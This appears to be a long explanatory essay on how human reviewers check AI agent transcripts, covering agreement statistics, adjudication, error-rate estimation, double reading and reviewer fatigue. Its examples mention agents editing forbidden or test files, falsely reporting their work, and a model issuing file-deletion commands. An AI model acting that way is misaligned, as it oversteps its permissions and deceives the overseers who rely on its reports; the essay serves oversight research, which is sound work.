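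In the content moderation study *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) had about ten online workers per comment judge whether comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages were personal attacks. The workers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.45. Employed moderators would have had more training and stricter rules than they did.

Kappas from different fields are hard to compare because the labels are more common in some fields than in others. Most of these documents and comments were far shorter than an agent transcript, so length can't be the main cause of disagreement. "Persuasion" and "deception" are vague in much the same way as "relevant" and "personal attack", so transcript reviewers who use such labels will probably have similar trouble agreeing.

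### When reviewers agree and are wrong

Two reviewers who give a transcript opposite labels can't both be right, so 20 disagreements mean at least 20 mistakes. Agreement doesn't limit the number of mistakes, because both reviewers can make the same ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts are bad. In 20 of them the agent changed a forbidden file, and in the other 30 it only gave a false report. If the rubric mentions forbidden files but not false reports, both reviewers may flag the same 20 transcripts and clear the rest. Kappa would then be 1, even though the reviewers found only 20 of the 50 bad transcripts, a recall of 40%.

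AI judges can make shared mistakes too. The panel described earlier unanimously accepted a false argument about null characters. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), three AI judges labelled reasoning traces, and each pair agreed on 77% to 82% of them. Their majority label matched a separate label, based on the model's internal activity, only 24% of the time. The judges' agreement with each other was no evidence that they were right, though the mismatch doesn't prove them wrong, because the two methods measured somewhat different things.

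Limiting what reviewers see can also raise agreement without improving the labels. Potts and Sudhof had two AI models classify failures in chats. Kappa was 0.62 when the models read the transcripts, 0.84 when both read the same short summary of warning signs, and 0.77 when they read the summary and the transcript together. The summary may have removed distractions, but models that read only the summary couldn't see what it left out.

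The same can happen to people who see a monitor's labels before giving their own. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), the automatic labels were visible during human review, and for 67 of 90 traces the reviewer confirmed all of them in a single step. The paper acknowledges that this favours agreement.

### Revising the rubric

Unclear instructions are a common cause of disagreement among reviewers. Smith and colleagues read 48 cases in which annotators had rejected the AI scorer's label. The scorer was wrong in 12, and ambiguity in the rubric caused nearly all of the other 36. One rubric question was whether an agent had offered to change its proposal. The scorer counted an offer at any point in the conversation, which matched the question's literal wording, but annotators did not count offers made after the other agent had rejected the proposal.

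Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tested the effect of instructions more directly. An AI model and native speakers of 11 languages read 179 transcripts of models solving maths problems. The AI and the speakers agreed almost perfectly on whether the final answer was right (kappa 0.93). They hardly agreed on whether a model that failed had noticed a necessary detail and then dropped it (0.09), although two people agreed reasonably well on that question (0.66). When the AI received the people's instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group of speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64.

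A pilot can show which rule needs work. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators independently classified 536 failures by teams of agents, and all three chose exactly the same categories in 52% of cases. Kappa was lowest (0.37) for the category covering agents that repeat themselves or stall. That category also accounted for 86 of the 123 labels that the researchers added in the final annotation, and they wrote an explicit decision rule for it. The billing run might need a similar rule, such as "count a forbidden edit even if the agent later undoes it".

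Letting reviewers choose more than one label also helps. In Beesetty's study, half of all failures fitted more than one category, but the classifier checked the categories in a fixed order and kept only the first match. One category's share of failures ranged from 26% to 76% depending on that order. The billing run has both a forbidden edit and a false report, so making reviewers pick a single "main" problem would make the results unstable in the same way.

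Merging categories can also raise agreement. Annotators in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had an average overlap of 0.82 on broad categories and 0.73 on detailed ones. The gain is modest, and a team that merges "forbidden edit" with "false report" can no longer count them separately.

### Calibration sessions

In a calibration session, reviewers label the same few transcripts, compare their answers and discuss the differences. Nepal and colleagues calibrated on 40 turns, revised their codebook, and then measured agreement on 200 new turns. Using new turns matters because reviewers who have already discussed a transcript may remember what they decided.

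Reviewers may need several rounds to reach agreement. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts tested their categories on a sample of 50 research-agent runs and needed five rounds to reach a kappa of 0.85. By then they had spent four rounds settling their differences, so new reviewers who have only the written rubric might agree less. Testing a few new reviewers would show how much of the experts' shared understanding is written in the rubric.

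A team can also set a target for agreement in advance. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes a procedure in which four AI models label five traces per round and revise the categories until the average kappa reaches 0.75 or they have completed five rounds. A human team could do the same, but should use more than five traces per round. With so few, kappa varies a lot by chance, and each extra round gives the team another chance to reach the target by luck.

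### Adjudication

An adjudicator can settle the disagreements that remain. In the example of 1,000 transcripts, the two reviewers disagreed about 20. At 27 minutes each, rereading those would take nine hours, whereas rereading all 1,000 would take 450. But the adjudicator would not see transcripts on which both reviewers made the same mistake, so it is worth adding a few on which they agreed.

Teams settle disagreements by majority vote, by discussion or by asking someone more senior. A vote is quick and evens out differences in strictness. In *The Collaboration Tax*, an AI judge agreed with the experts' majority label for invented values with a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.40 among the experts themselves. The three experts in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* instead discussed their disagreements until everyone was persuaded. Discussion lets a lone reviewer who has spotted something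 try to convince the others, but a confident colleague could also talk that reviewer out of a correct answer.

The rule for settling disagreements shouldn't favour the result someone hopes for. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), two annotators checked the paper's labels on 500 reasoning traces. For 12 of the disputed traces, the researchers sided with whichever annotator had matched the paper's label. They disclosed this and calculated that doing so could raise the reported agreement by at most 2.4 percentage points.

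Agreement should be measured from the labels people gave before any discussion, because only those indicate how reliable one person would be alone. Zhan and colleagues' two annotators had a kappa of 0.83 before they talked through their differences and 1.0 afterward.

### Estimating each reviewer's error rates

Some reviewers flag more readily than others. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), an AI judge decided that a model had deferred to a source in 79 of 100 reasoning traces, while a person found this in 54. A majority vote gives every flag the same weight despite these differences.

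*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) proposed a method that estimates the true labels and each reviewer's error rates together. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, estimates the error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats.

In this invented example, reviewers A, B and C each read the same 100 transcripts.

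| Who flags the transcript | Transcripts | Majority vote | Probability that it is bad, after one round |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| A, B and C | 8 | Bad | 99.9% |
| A and B | 8 | Bad | 99% |
| A and C | 2 | Bad | 71% |
| B and C | 2 | Bad | 71% |
| A only | 2 | Harmless | 32% |
| B only | 2 | Harmless | 32% |
| C only | 18 | Harmless | 0.7% |
| Nobody | 58 | Harmless | 0.1% |

The majority vote gives a first guess of 20 bad transcripts and 80 harmless ones. If that guess is right, A flagged 18 of the 20 bad transcripts (90% recall) and 2 of the 80 harmless ones (a 2.5% false positive rate). B's figures are the same. C flagged 12 of the 20 bad transcripts (60%) and 18 of the 80 harmless ones (22.5%).

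The next step is to work out how likely each pattern of flags would be for a bad transcript and for a harmless one. If only A flags a transcript, then A has caught something that B and C missed, or A has raised a false alarm:

bad: 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.0072

harmless: 0.80 × 0.025 × 0.975 × 0.775 ≈ 0.0151

If only A flagged the transcript, the probability that it is bad is 0.0072 / (0.0072 + 0.0151), or about 32%. The same calculation gives 0.7% for a transcript that only C flagged. A majority vote would clear both transcripts, but the one A flagged is worth reviewing again.

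The next round uses these probabilities instead of the votes. C's estimated recall, for example, drops from 60% to 54%. The rounds continue until the estimates stop changing.

The method needs at least three reviewers for a yes-or-no label, unless the team has other information. Two reviewers' labels give three independent frequencies, which are too few to estimate five unknowns (the prevalence, plus each reviewer's recall and false positive rate). Three reviewers' labels give seven frequencies for seven unknowns. The method also needs a reasonable number of bad transcripts, so it suits common faults better than rare misconduct.

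Its main weakness is that it assumes reviewers make mistakes independently. If A and B trained together and both overlook false reports, their agreement counts as strong evidence, and C gets a lower rating for disagreeing. Only an outside check, such as transcripts with known answers, can reveal the shared mistake.

### Disagreements worth keeping

Adjudication works well when reviewers dispute something they can look up, such as whether the agent had read the instruction it broke, but less well when the transcript supports more than one reading, as with the OpenAI model that responded to repeated questions about the time by issuing commands to delete files. Forcing reviewers to choose one label in such cases would make the record look more certain than the evidence justifies. Someone investigating the case later would learn more from both labels and the reasons for them.

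A pattern of disagreement can also expose a fault in the test itself. The AI reviewer in Beesetty's study reported the dropped-detail failure 1.81 times as often as the native speakers did. The excess came largely from a small group of problems whose Bengali and Chinese translations had lost an essential clause. The models under review had solved the problem as written, but the reference answer belonged to the original version, and the AI reviewer counted the mismatch as bad reasoning. Without those problems, the ratio was 1.17. It makes sense for review teams to store every reviewer's original label as well as the final one, because the researchers could not have traced these disagreements from final labels alone.

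## How many people should read the same transcript?

Comparing reviewers requires at least two people to read the same transcript, and every second reading takes time from a transcript nobody has opened. Suppose that a team has time for 1,000 readings and that each reviewer recognises 70% of the bad transcripts they read. At prevalence *p*, reading 1,000 transcripts once catches

1,000 × *p* × 0.70 = 700*p*

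bad transcripts. Reading 500 transcripts twice catches

500 × *p* × (1 − 0.30²) = 455*p*,

even if the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. If 2% of transcripts are bad, that is 14 cases against 9.

A second reader can only add what the first reader missed. If reviewers catch 70% of the problems in a transcript, rereading a random transcript will on average turn up 30% as many new problems as reading a new one, and even fewer if the reviewers are better.

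Giving each transcript to a single reader is usually also best when the labels serve to compare two monitors. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, one label on each of many items identifies the better of two classifiers more reliably than majority votes on fewer items. A majority vote of three raises the measured gap between the classifiers by at most a factor of 1.5, while labelling three times as many items is equivalent to raising it by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The rare exceptions include cases where new items are expensive, which could apply to agent evaluations because every extra run costs money.

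Experiments with human labels also support spreading ratings across more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that machine translation rankings were more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were rated twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which used labels of emotion in conversations, found that spreading the budget did better in all 15 comparisons, but it warns against treating this as a universal rule.

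Matters of opinion can need many more readers. For a set of comments rated for toxicity, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per comment rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis allowed for separate groups of raters working on separate batches. Whether an agent was "manipulative" may be a matter of opinion, unlike whether it changed a forbidden file.

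### When a second reading pays

The calculation above assumes that unread transcripts are as likely to be bad as the ones already read, which is often false. Flagged transcripts that a reviewer has cleared can be bad far more often than unflagged ones, so rereading them is a better use of time. In the first monitor example, 80 of the 278 flagged transcripts were bad. A reviewer with 70% recall would find 56 of the 80 and clear the other 222 transcripts, 24 of them bad.

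A second reading also makes sense when a mistake would have serious consequences. Before a company withdraws a model or publicly reports an act of sabotage, it is worth having a colleague spend an hour or two reading the transcript.

The other good reason is measurement, since kappa and the Dawid–Skene method both need several labels per transcript. British breast screening already uses duplicate readings this way. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* describes an audit that collects the cancers only one of two readers caught over a year, calculates each reader's hits and misses, and reports the results to them.

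### Shared blind spots

Two independent readers with 70% recall would together catch 91% of bad transcripts. Real readers share training, a rubric and the same incomplete record, so they tend to miss the same things. Suppose that a fifth of bad transcripts are invisible to everyone. A reader whose overall recall is 70% must then be catching 87.5% of the visible ones, and two such readers catch

0.80 × (1 − 0.125²) ≈ 79%.

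| Readers per transcript | Recall if errors are independent | Recall if a fifth of cases are invisible |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 79% |
| 3 | 97% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 80% |

The team could not tell from a single reader's results which column it was in. In the right-hand column, a third reader adds almost nothing, and the team would gain more by changing the rubric, giving reviewers more of the record, or bringing in someone with different expertise. In the extreme case, which Dorner and Hardt point out, reviewers are all right about the same items and all wrong about the rest, so voting has no benefit.

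### Either, both or majority

When two people read the same transcript, the team also needs a rule for combining their judgments. Requiring both to flag it raises hardly any false alarms, but catches fewer bad transcripts than acting on either reader's flag. A majority vote of three readers falls between these rules on both counts.

In the table below, 20 of 1,000 transcripts are bad. Each reader catches 70% of the bad transcripts, wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, and makes errors independently of the other readers. The count of readings excludes any that could not change the result. For example, if a transcript counts as flagged only when both readers flag it, nobody needs to reread one that the first reader cleared.

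| Rule | Readings | Bad transcripts caught | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One reader | 1,000 | 14 | 49 |
| Either of two flags | 1,937 | 18 | 96 |
| Both of two flag | 1,063 | 10 | 2 |
| Majority of three | 2,102 | 16 | 7 |

The majority vote needs only about 100 more readings than having two people read every transcript, because the third person reads only those on which the first two disagreed. "Either flags" suits a search for serious misconduct, if someone has time to check the extra flagged transcripts. "Both flag" suits a decision that would be hard to reverse, but it is a poor rule for a first search because it catches fewer bad transcripts than one person working alone.

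Shared errors weaken these rules too. If a transcript looks suspicious to every reviewer for the same innocent reason, requiring a second reviewer to flag it will not remove the false alarm.

### Estimating what both readers missed

Two reviewers' findings can also indicate how much neither of them found. Suppose that one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 20 problems. If that reviewer finds half of everything, the 15 must be half of a total of 30. In general, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ findings and *m* in common,

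estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the reviewers found 25 different problems, so about five remain unseen. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked.

The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. If the overlap were 8 instead of 10, the estimate would be about 38 problems in total, with 10 or 11 unseen. Reviewers must also decide which findings are real and which are duplicates before counting.

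Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 bad transcripts, neither reader can detect the problems in 20 of them, and each reader finds 70 of the other 80. They would have about 61 in common, which gives an estimated total of 80. Problems that are merely hard to spot have a similar but weaker effect, because both readers mostly find the easy ones. If the reviewers look for different things, their lists overlap less than they would by chance and the estimate is too high, so a team that gives each reviewer a separate question should not use this formula.

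Software engineers have used the method on inspections since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The most useful test is *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). It used data from NASA software professionals who had inspected documents with 15 to 29 known defects, combined the inspectors into simulated teams of two to six, and compared the estimates from several versions of the method with the true totals. The estimates were generally too low. No version was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors, and the best one for three inspectors was typically 27% too low. Some versions were closer on average but occasionally overestimated wildly.

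*Evaluation of capture-recapture models* (2008) used defects that arose naturally in student projects and found that the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. With a pair of transcript reviewers, it seems best for the team to read more if the estimate suggests many unseen problems, and to treat an estimate of zero as weak evidence that none exist.

Software inspection offers less guidance on the number of reviewers. Briand and colleagues cite one experiment that found an advantage in a single inspector working with the document's author, a field study that used teams of three or four, and data that put the best size at three to five. At Google, fewer than a quarter of code changes had more than one reviewer. The larger team sizes probably don't apply to transcript review, because inspection teams try to find every defect in a document that may have dozens, while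 one clear violation is often enough to decide what happens to a transcript.

### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening provides the best large-scale evidence on double reading, because cancers that appear later reveal many of the readers' misses. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that the European standard is two readers, with a third to settle disagreements, while single reading is the norm in the United States.

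Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch breast screenings. Two of thirteen radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's verdict, and the clinic called a woman back if either one flagged her.

| | Cancers caught | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| First reader | 616 | 2,312 |
| Added by the second reader | 82 | 530 |
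| Both together | 698 | 2,842 |

Another 162 cancers appeared before the next screening, and a separate check caught six more. The first readers had therefore found 71% of the 866 known cancers, and the pairs had found 81%. Two independent readers who each found 71% would together have found about 92%. The second readers came from the same team and were presumably about as good, yet they found only a third of the cancers the first readers had missed. Some of the later cancers were probably not visible on the mammogram, so adding readers would not have helped find them. These figures are very close to those in the invented example with the invisible fifth.

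The extra cancers were also less serious on average. Taylor-Phillips et al. found the same pattern in England, where second readers alone caught 627 of 7,055 cancers, and these tended to be smaller and of lower grade. Some might never have harmed the patient. A transcript team that tries double reading should count the added cases and check how severe they are.

How a clinic handles disagreements between readers largely determines the number of false alarms. In the Dutch programme, the second reader increased call-backs by 21%. In a Spanish programme with 28,636 women, readers who disagreed discussed the case or referred it to an arbiter, and double reading increased call-backs by only 3%. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports that double reading there also raised the number of cancers caught from 137 to 148.

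A second reader adds little to the cost of screening mammograms. A Dutch screening cost €66 in 2014, and Coolen and colleagues put the radiologists' share at less than a tenth. With agent transcripts, the human reading is often the most expensive part, so evidence that favours reading every mammogram twice doesn't justify doing the same for every transcript.

### Does a second reader make the first one careless?

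Coolen and colleagues could not be sure that their first readers would have read the same way without a second reader to catch what they missed. Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for the tendency to make less effort in a group, and experiments have found it in tasks similar to transcript review.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants checked an automated system for failures while doing other tasks. People who shared the checking with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone, and the pairs together did no better than one person. The loss disappeared when participants expected feedback on their individual performance.

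A drop of that size would cancel most of the gain from double reading. If each reader's recall fell from 70% to 52.5%, two independent readers would catch 77% of bad transcripts instead of 91%. If a fifth of cases were also invisible, they would catch about 71%, one percentage point more than a single reader with 70% recall, for twice the reading time.

Two nurses often check a medicine before giving it to a patient. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking* (2026) is a randomised trial in which 82 nurses did simulated medication rounds with planted errors. Nurses checking alone found 66.3% of the errors, and pairs who checked independently found 77.7%. Pairs would have found 89% if their mistakes had been fully independent. The gain came entirely from experienced nurses, who found 63.2% alone and 82.5% in pairs. Nurses with under five years' experience found 73.0% alone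 and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be chance. However, these newer nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers.

Johanna Westbrook, who led the trial, argues against mandatory double-checking in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026). She cites her team's observations of more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital, where only 1% of double-checks were truly independent and double-checking was not associated with fewer errors. She also cites an American intensive care unit that dropped the requirement and had no rise in errors over 40 months. She would let nurses decide when a second check is worthwhile.

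This is a strong case against double-checking as hospitals usually practise it, but a weaker one against independent checks by experienced staff, which did well in her own trial. A transcript team can also enforce independence more easily than a busy ward can, because the second reader can work at another time and without seeing the first reader's notes. The team could also give reviewers individual feedback and not tell them which transcripts will get a second reading.

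### Blind and sequential reading

A second reviewer can read the transcript blind, without knowing the first reviewer's verdict, or sequentially, after seeing the verdict and perhaps the reasons for it. Sequential reading is faster because the second reviewer can go straight to the suspicious step, but it makes them more likely to copy the first verdict.

*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) had 198 people look for misrouted trains in pairs. The pairs were more accurate when their members checked independently than when they worked together. In English breast screening, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* found signs that second readers who could see the first reader's decision copied some decisions to call women back. A copied decision looks like agreement, so the case never goes to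 the arbiter, who might have overruled a false alarm.

Blinding has a different effect where any single flag leads to a call-back. Coolen and colleagues cite an earlier Dutch comparison in which blind reading caught a larger share of cancers but also caused more false alarms, likely because readers who saw a colleague's "clear" verdict were less willing to contradict it.

Seeing an earlier answer isn't always harmful. The University of Marburg's *Article on Sequential Collaboration published in the journal Decision* (2022) describes three experiments in which groups of four to six people answered general knowledge questions or located cities on maps. When each person could revise the previous answer, the final answers were about as accurate as the average of independent ones. But unlike a misplaced city on a map, which the next person can see, a "clear" verdict on a long transcript doesn't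 show the next reviewer where to look for what the first one overlooked.

Blind reading is better for finding missed cases and measuring error. Sequential reading is enough for confirming a specific flag, such as whether an agent edited a test file. A team can combine them by having the second reviewer record a verdict before opening the first reviewer's notes. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on nurses, recommends the same order.

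### A staged rule

A sensible arrangement is to have one person read most transcripts, give uncertain or severe cases to a second reader, and have two people read a small random share of the rest. The order in which transcripts get a second reading matters. In the earlier example, the reviewer cleared 222 flagged transcripts and missed 24 cases among them. Suppose the reviewer was unsure about 60 of the 222, and those 60 include half of the missed cases. The table assumes that the next reader catches 70% of the missed cases in the transcripts they read.

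| Transcripts for the next reader | Number | Bad | Readings per bad case found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cleared, but the reviewer was unsure | 60 | 12 | 7 |
| Cleared with confidence | 162 | 12 | 19 |
| Never flagged by the monitor | 9,722 | 20 | 694 |

Giving uncertain cases a second reader first works only if reviewers tend to be unsure about the cases where a second reader would find something. The Spanish study also tested a staged rule, with two readers for a woman's first screening and one for later screenings. This rule caught 138 cancers, one more than single reading throughout. By contrast, *Minority Reports* (2025) predicted which image labels were likely to contradict the majority, and in simulations this cut the number of labels by over 60% with a small loss of quality. A transcript team could test its own rule by comparing how often second readers find something in uncertain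 cases and in confident ones.

Severe cases should get a second reader even when the first is certain. The second reader may need only minutes to confirm the flagged action, but needs to read the whole transcript afresh to judge intent.

The team needs the random share because confident mistakes never enter the uncertain pile. A tenth of the 162 confident clearances is 16 transcripts, which would include about one missed case, too few to estimate an error rate. After 20 similar batches, the team would have reread 324 transcripts, and the second readers would have found about 17 of the 24 missed cases in them. These readings should be blind and look like ordinary work in the queue. Changing the pairs also helps, because two people who always read together may never discover what they both overlook.

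## How long can a person review well?

The calculations so far use a fixed recall for each reviewer, such as 70%, but a real reviewer's recall probably varies. Attention can fade during a long session. People also overlook things because they are rare, and they skim when they have too much to read. Some transcripts are also distressing. These problems need different remedies. For example, a break might restore a reviewer's attention, but it won't change how rare misconduct is.

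### Attention over a session

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in regular steps and tried to report its occasional double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment with a similar dial, 30-second interruptions every five minutes made the decline much smaller. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15.

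A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies to compare people's sensitivity (their ability to tell targets from everything else) at the start and end of a session. Sensitivity fell in most conditions. The average effect size was 0.71, which researchers usually consider medium to large.

Psychologists still dispute whether people lose sensitivity, become more reluctant to report a target, or stop looking for a few moments. Most people in these experiments raise almost no false alarms. If they become more reluctant to report anything, their correct reports fall but their false alarms can't fall much further, and the usual formulas then show a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues tested this by having people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group, they added near misses, such as animals without four legs, to produce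 more false alarms. When they compared only the targets and the near misses, sensitivity held steady and people had just become more reluctant to respond. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured declines are such artefacts, but think dismissing them all goes too far.

If reviewers become more reluctant to flag things, telling them to flag doubtful cases might help, but if their attention lapses, they need breaks.

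Transcript review also differs from watching a dial, where a double step is gone in a moment. Text stays on the screen, so reviewers can set their own pace and reread. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays in view, so 30 minutes shouldn't be treated as a firm limit for reading transcripts. But close reading can take 75 minutes or more per transcript, and a reviewer who skims a passage may never go back to it.

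No study seems to have measured how accurately people read AI transcripts as a session goes on. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) comes fairly close. It reports three user studies in which people checked the recorded steps of an agent that operates a computer. Participants using the existing display missed small but important errors. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The studies compared displays and did not examine the effect of time spent reviewing, but they suggest that a reviewer's speed and confidence are poor evidence of accuracy.

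### Missing what is rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search artificial images of baggage for targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of the images contained one as when 50% did. Later experiments found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

The effect can be very large for the rarest items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap.

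Some misses happen because people press "absent" out of habit after hundreds of empty images. In easy searches, the effect of rare targets can disappear if people have a chance to correct their last answer, but it persists in harder searches. Reviewers rarely decide about a transcript in a few seconds, so these habitual errors probably matter little in transcript review.

Boredom may matter more. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each complete 1,420 searches online. The target appeared in 10% of the searches for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect in most of the analyses. If that holds for longer tasks, breaks could reduce the rare-target effect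 as well as fatigue.

In the earlier example of a million transcripts, only 1.7% of those the monitor flagged were bad, or 850 in all. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of bad transcripts when half of their queue is bad, and 40% when only 1% or 2% is. They would find 510 of the 850. With the improved monitor, nearly half of the flagged transcripts were bad, so the same reviewers would find about 765. Fewer false alarms might therefore make reviewers more accurate, as well as saving them time. The size of the gain is uncertain because the experiments had people search pictures for a matter of seconds, not read transcripts.

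Many attempts to reduce the rare-target effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including forcing people to wait before answering, filming them, and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. In one experiment, the effect disappeared when people picked the item that most resembled the target instead of answering yes or no. But it returned in a follow-up where they also had to decide whether the chosen item was a target.

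The first half of that procedure could still be useful. On the review form, reviewers could note the most suspicious step in every transcript, even when they clear the transcript. A second person could then check those steps quickly without relying on the first reviewer's verdict.

### Speed, size and order

The best-known figures on review speed come from Smart Bear Software, a company that sold review software. In CM Crossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever*, the company describes how 50 developers at Cisco used its product for ten months to complete 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. Reviewers found far fewer defects per 1,000 lines when a review covered more than 200 lines. The company recommends reviewing at most 400 lines at a time, no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and for no more than an hour.

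The evidence for the one-hour limit is weaker than it looks. The article derives the limit by dividing 400 lines by 400 lines an hour, and presents no data on how reviewers' performance changed during a session. It refers to other research showing a decline after 60 to 90 minutes, but doesn't name any studies.

The size limit has problems too. The average review covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, although a few huge reviews may have raised the average. Large changes often contain repetitive edits, such as renaming something throughout a program, which may simply have fewer defects per line. According to a post on mikeconley.ca, the researchers did not fully trust the defect counts logged by the software, so they counted defects by hand in 300 randomly chosen reviews.

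In a later experiment on file order, described in *First Come First Served* (2022), developers had 64% lower odds of finding a defect when its file was shown last rather than first. If 60% of developers would find it in the first file, for example, about 35% would find it in the last. This effect was for a corner-case defect, one that appears only in unusual circumstances, so order may matter less for other kinds.

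The size of a change also affects how much attention each file gets. In *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a file's odds of receiving a comment fell by about 8.7% with each additional file in the change, so ten more files would reduce the odds by about 60%. Files near the top received more comments, but over 57% of those files later needed bug fixes, so comments are an imperfect measure of careful reading.

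Long transcripts could produce the same pattern. In the billing run described earlier, the agent's false report comes at the end, where a tired reader may be skimming. Reviewers can't shuffle the steps of a run, but they can read the instructions and final report first and then work through the middle. If two people read the same transcript, one could read the later half first, as long as both read the instructions before anything else.

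Reviewers will almost certainly rush if their quotas don't account for transcript length. Suppose a reviewer must finish 16 transcripts in an eight-hour day, or one every 30 minutes. At 250 words a minute, they could read 7,500 words in that time, which is enough to finish a 5,000-word transcript but covers only a tenth of a 75,000-word one.

A fairer time budget might allow five minutes per transcript plus four minutes per 1,000 words. The short transcript would then get 25 minutes and the long one just over five hours. If five hours is more than the team can spare, the team should decide which parts to skip and record the decision. Otherwise each reviewer will skip different parts, and nobody will know what went unread.

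### Parole rulings before and after a break

A 2011 study of 1,112 rulings from Israeli parole hearings, by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, is often cited as proof that tired people make worse decisions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a food break. The researchers suggested that mentally tired judges choose the easier option of keeping someone in prison.

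Critics objected that the order of cases was not random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that prisoners without lawyers, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last in each session. The original researchers replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge who never tires could produce much the same pattern. Favourable rulings took longer on average (7.4 minutes, compared with 5.2), so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will tend to postpone the favourable ones. In his simulation, 36% of all cases deserved a favourable ruling. With five minutes left, 12% of those cases would still fit into the session, compared with 46% of the others. The favourable share of the cases that fit is therefore

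(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%.

The explanation works only if judges can guess roughly how long the next case will take. The original researchers said that judges did not know the details of upcoming cases, but Glöckner points out that the thickness of a file or the presence of a lawyer might be enough for a rough guess.

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed a new set of 804 rulings and found a smaller decline, from about 60% to 30%. Officials told them that the prison service had set the order at random. The decline remained when they compared only prisoners with the same legal representation, and they found little sign that judges were managing the length of their sessions. This makes a real effect more plausible, but the data come from the same courts, and two of the researchers also worked on the original study.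 The original estimate was almost certainly too high, and the study is a poor basis for scheduling transcript reviewers' lunch breaks.

Glöckner's objection also applies to review teams' own records. Flagging a transcript usually takes longer than clearing it, because the reviewer has to write up the evidence. If reviewers save long or complicated transcripts for after lunch, their records will show fewer flags just before lunch even if nobody is tired. A team that wants to measure fatigue from its records needs to assign transcripts in random order and make sure reviewers keep to it.

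### Growing used to the agent

Reviewers may also become less careful over months, which a break is unlikely to fix. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The tenth of reviews done with the most experience had 22% fewer comments on specific lines than the tenth done with the least.

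The rise does not seem to reflect growing leniency in general. In the same software projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. The agents' changes stayed about the same size. But Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agents' code, and all four of the main agents received updates during the period. If the code improved, approving more of it with fewer comments could have been reasonable.

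The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show that people were reading more slowly.

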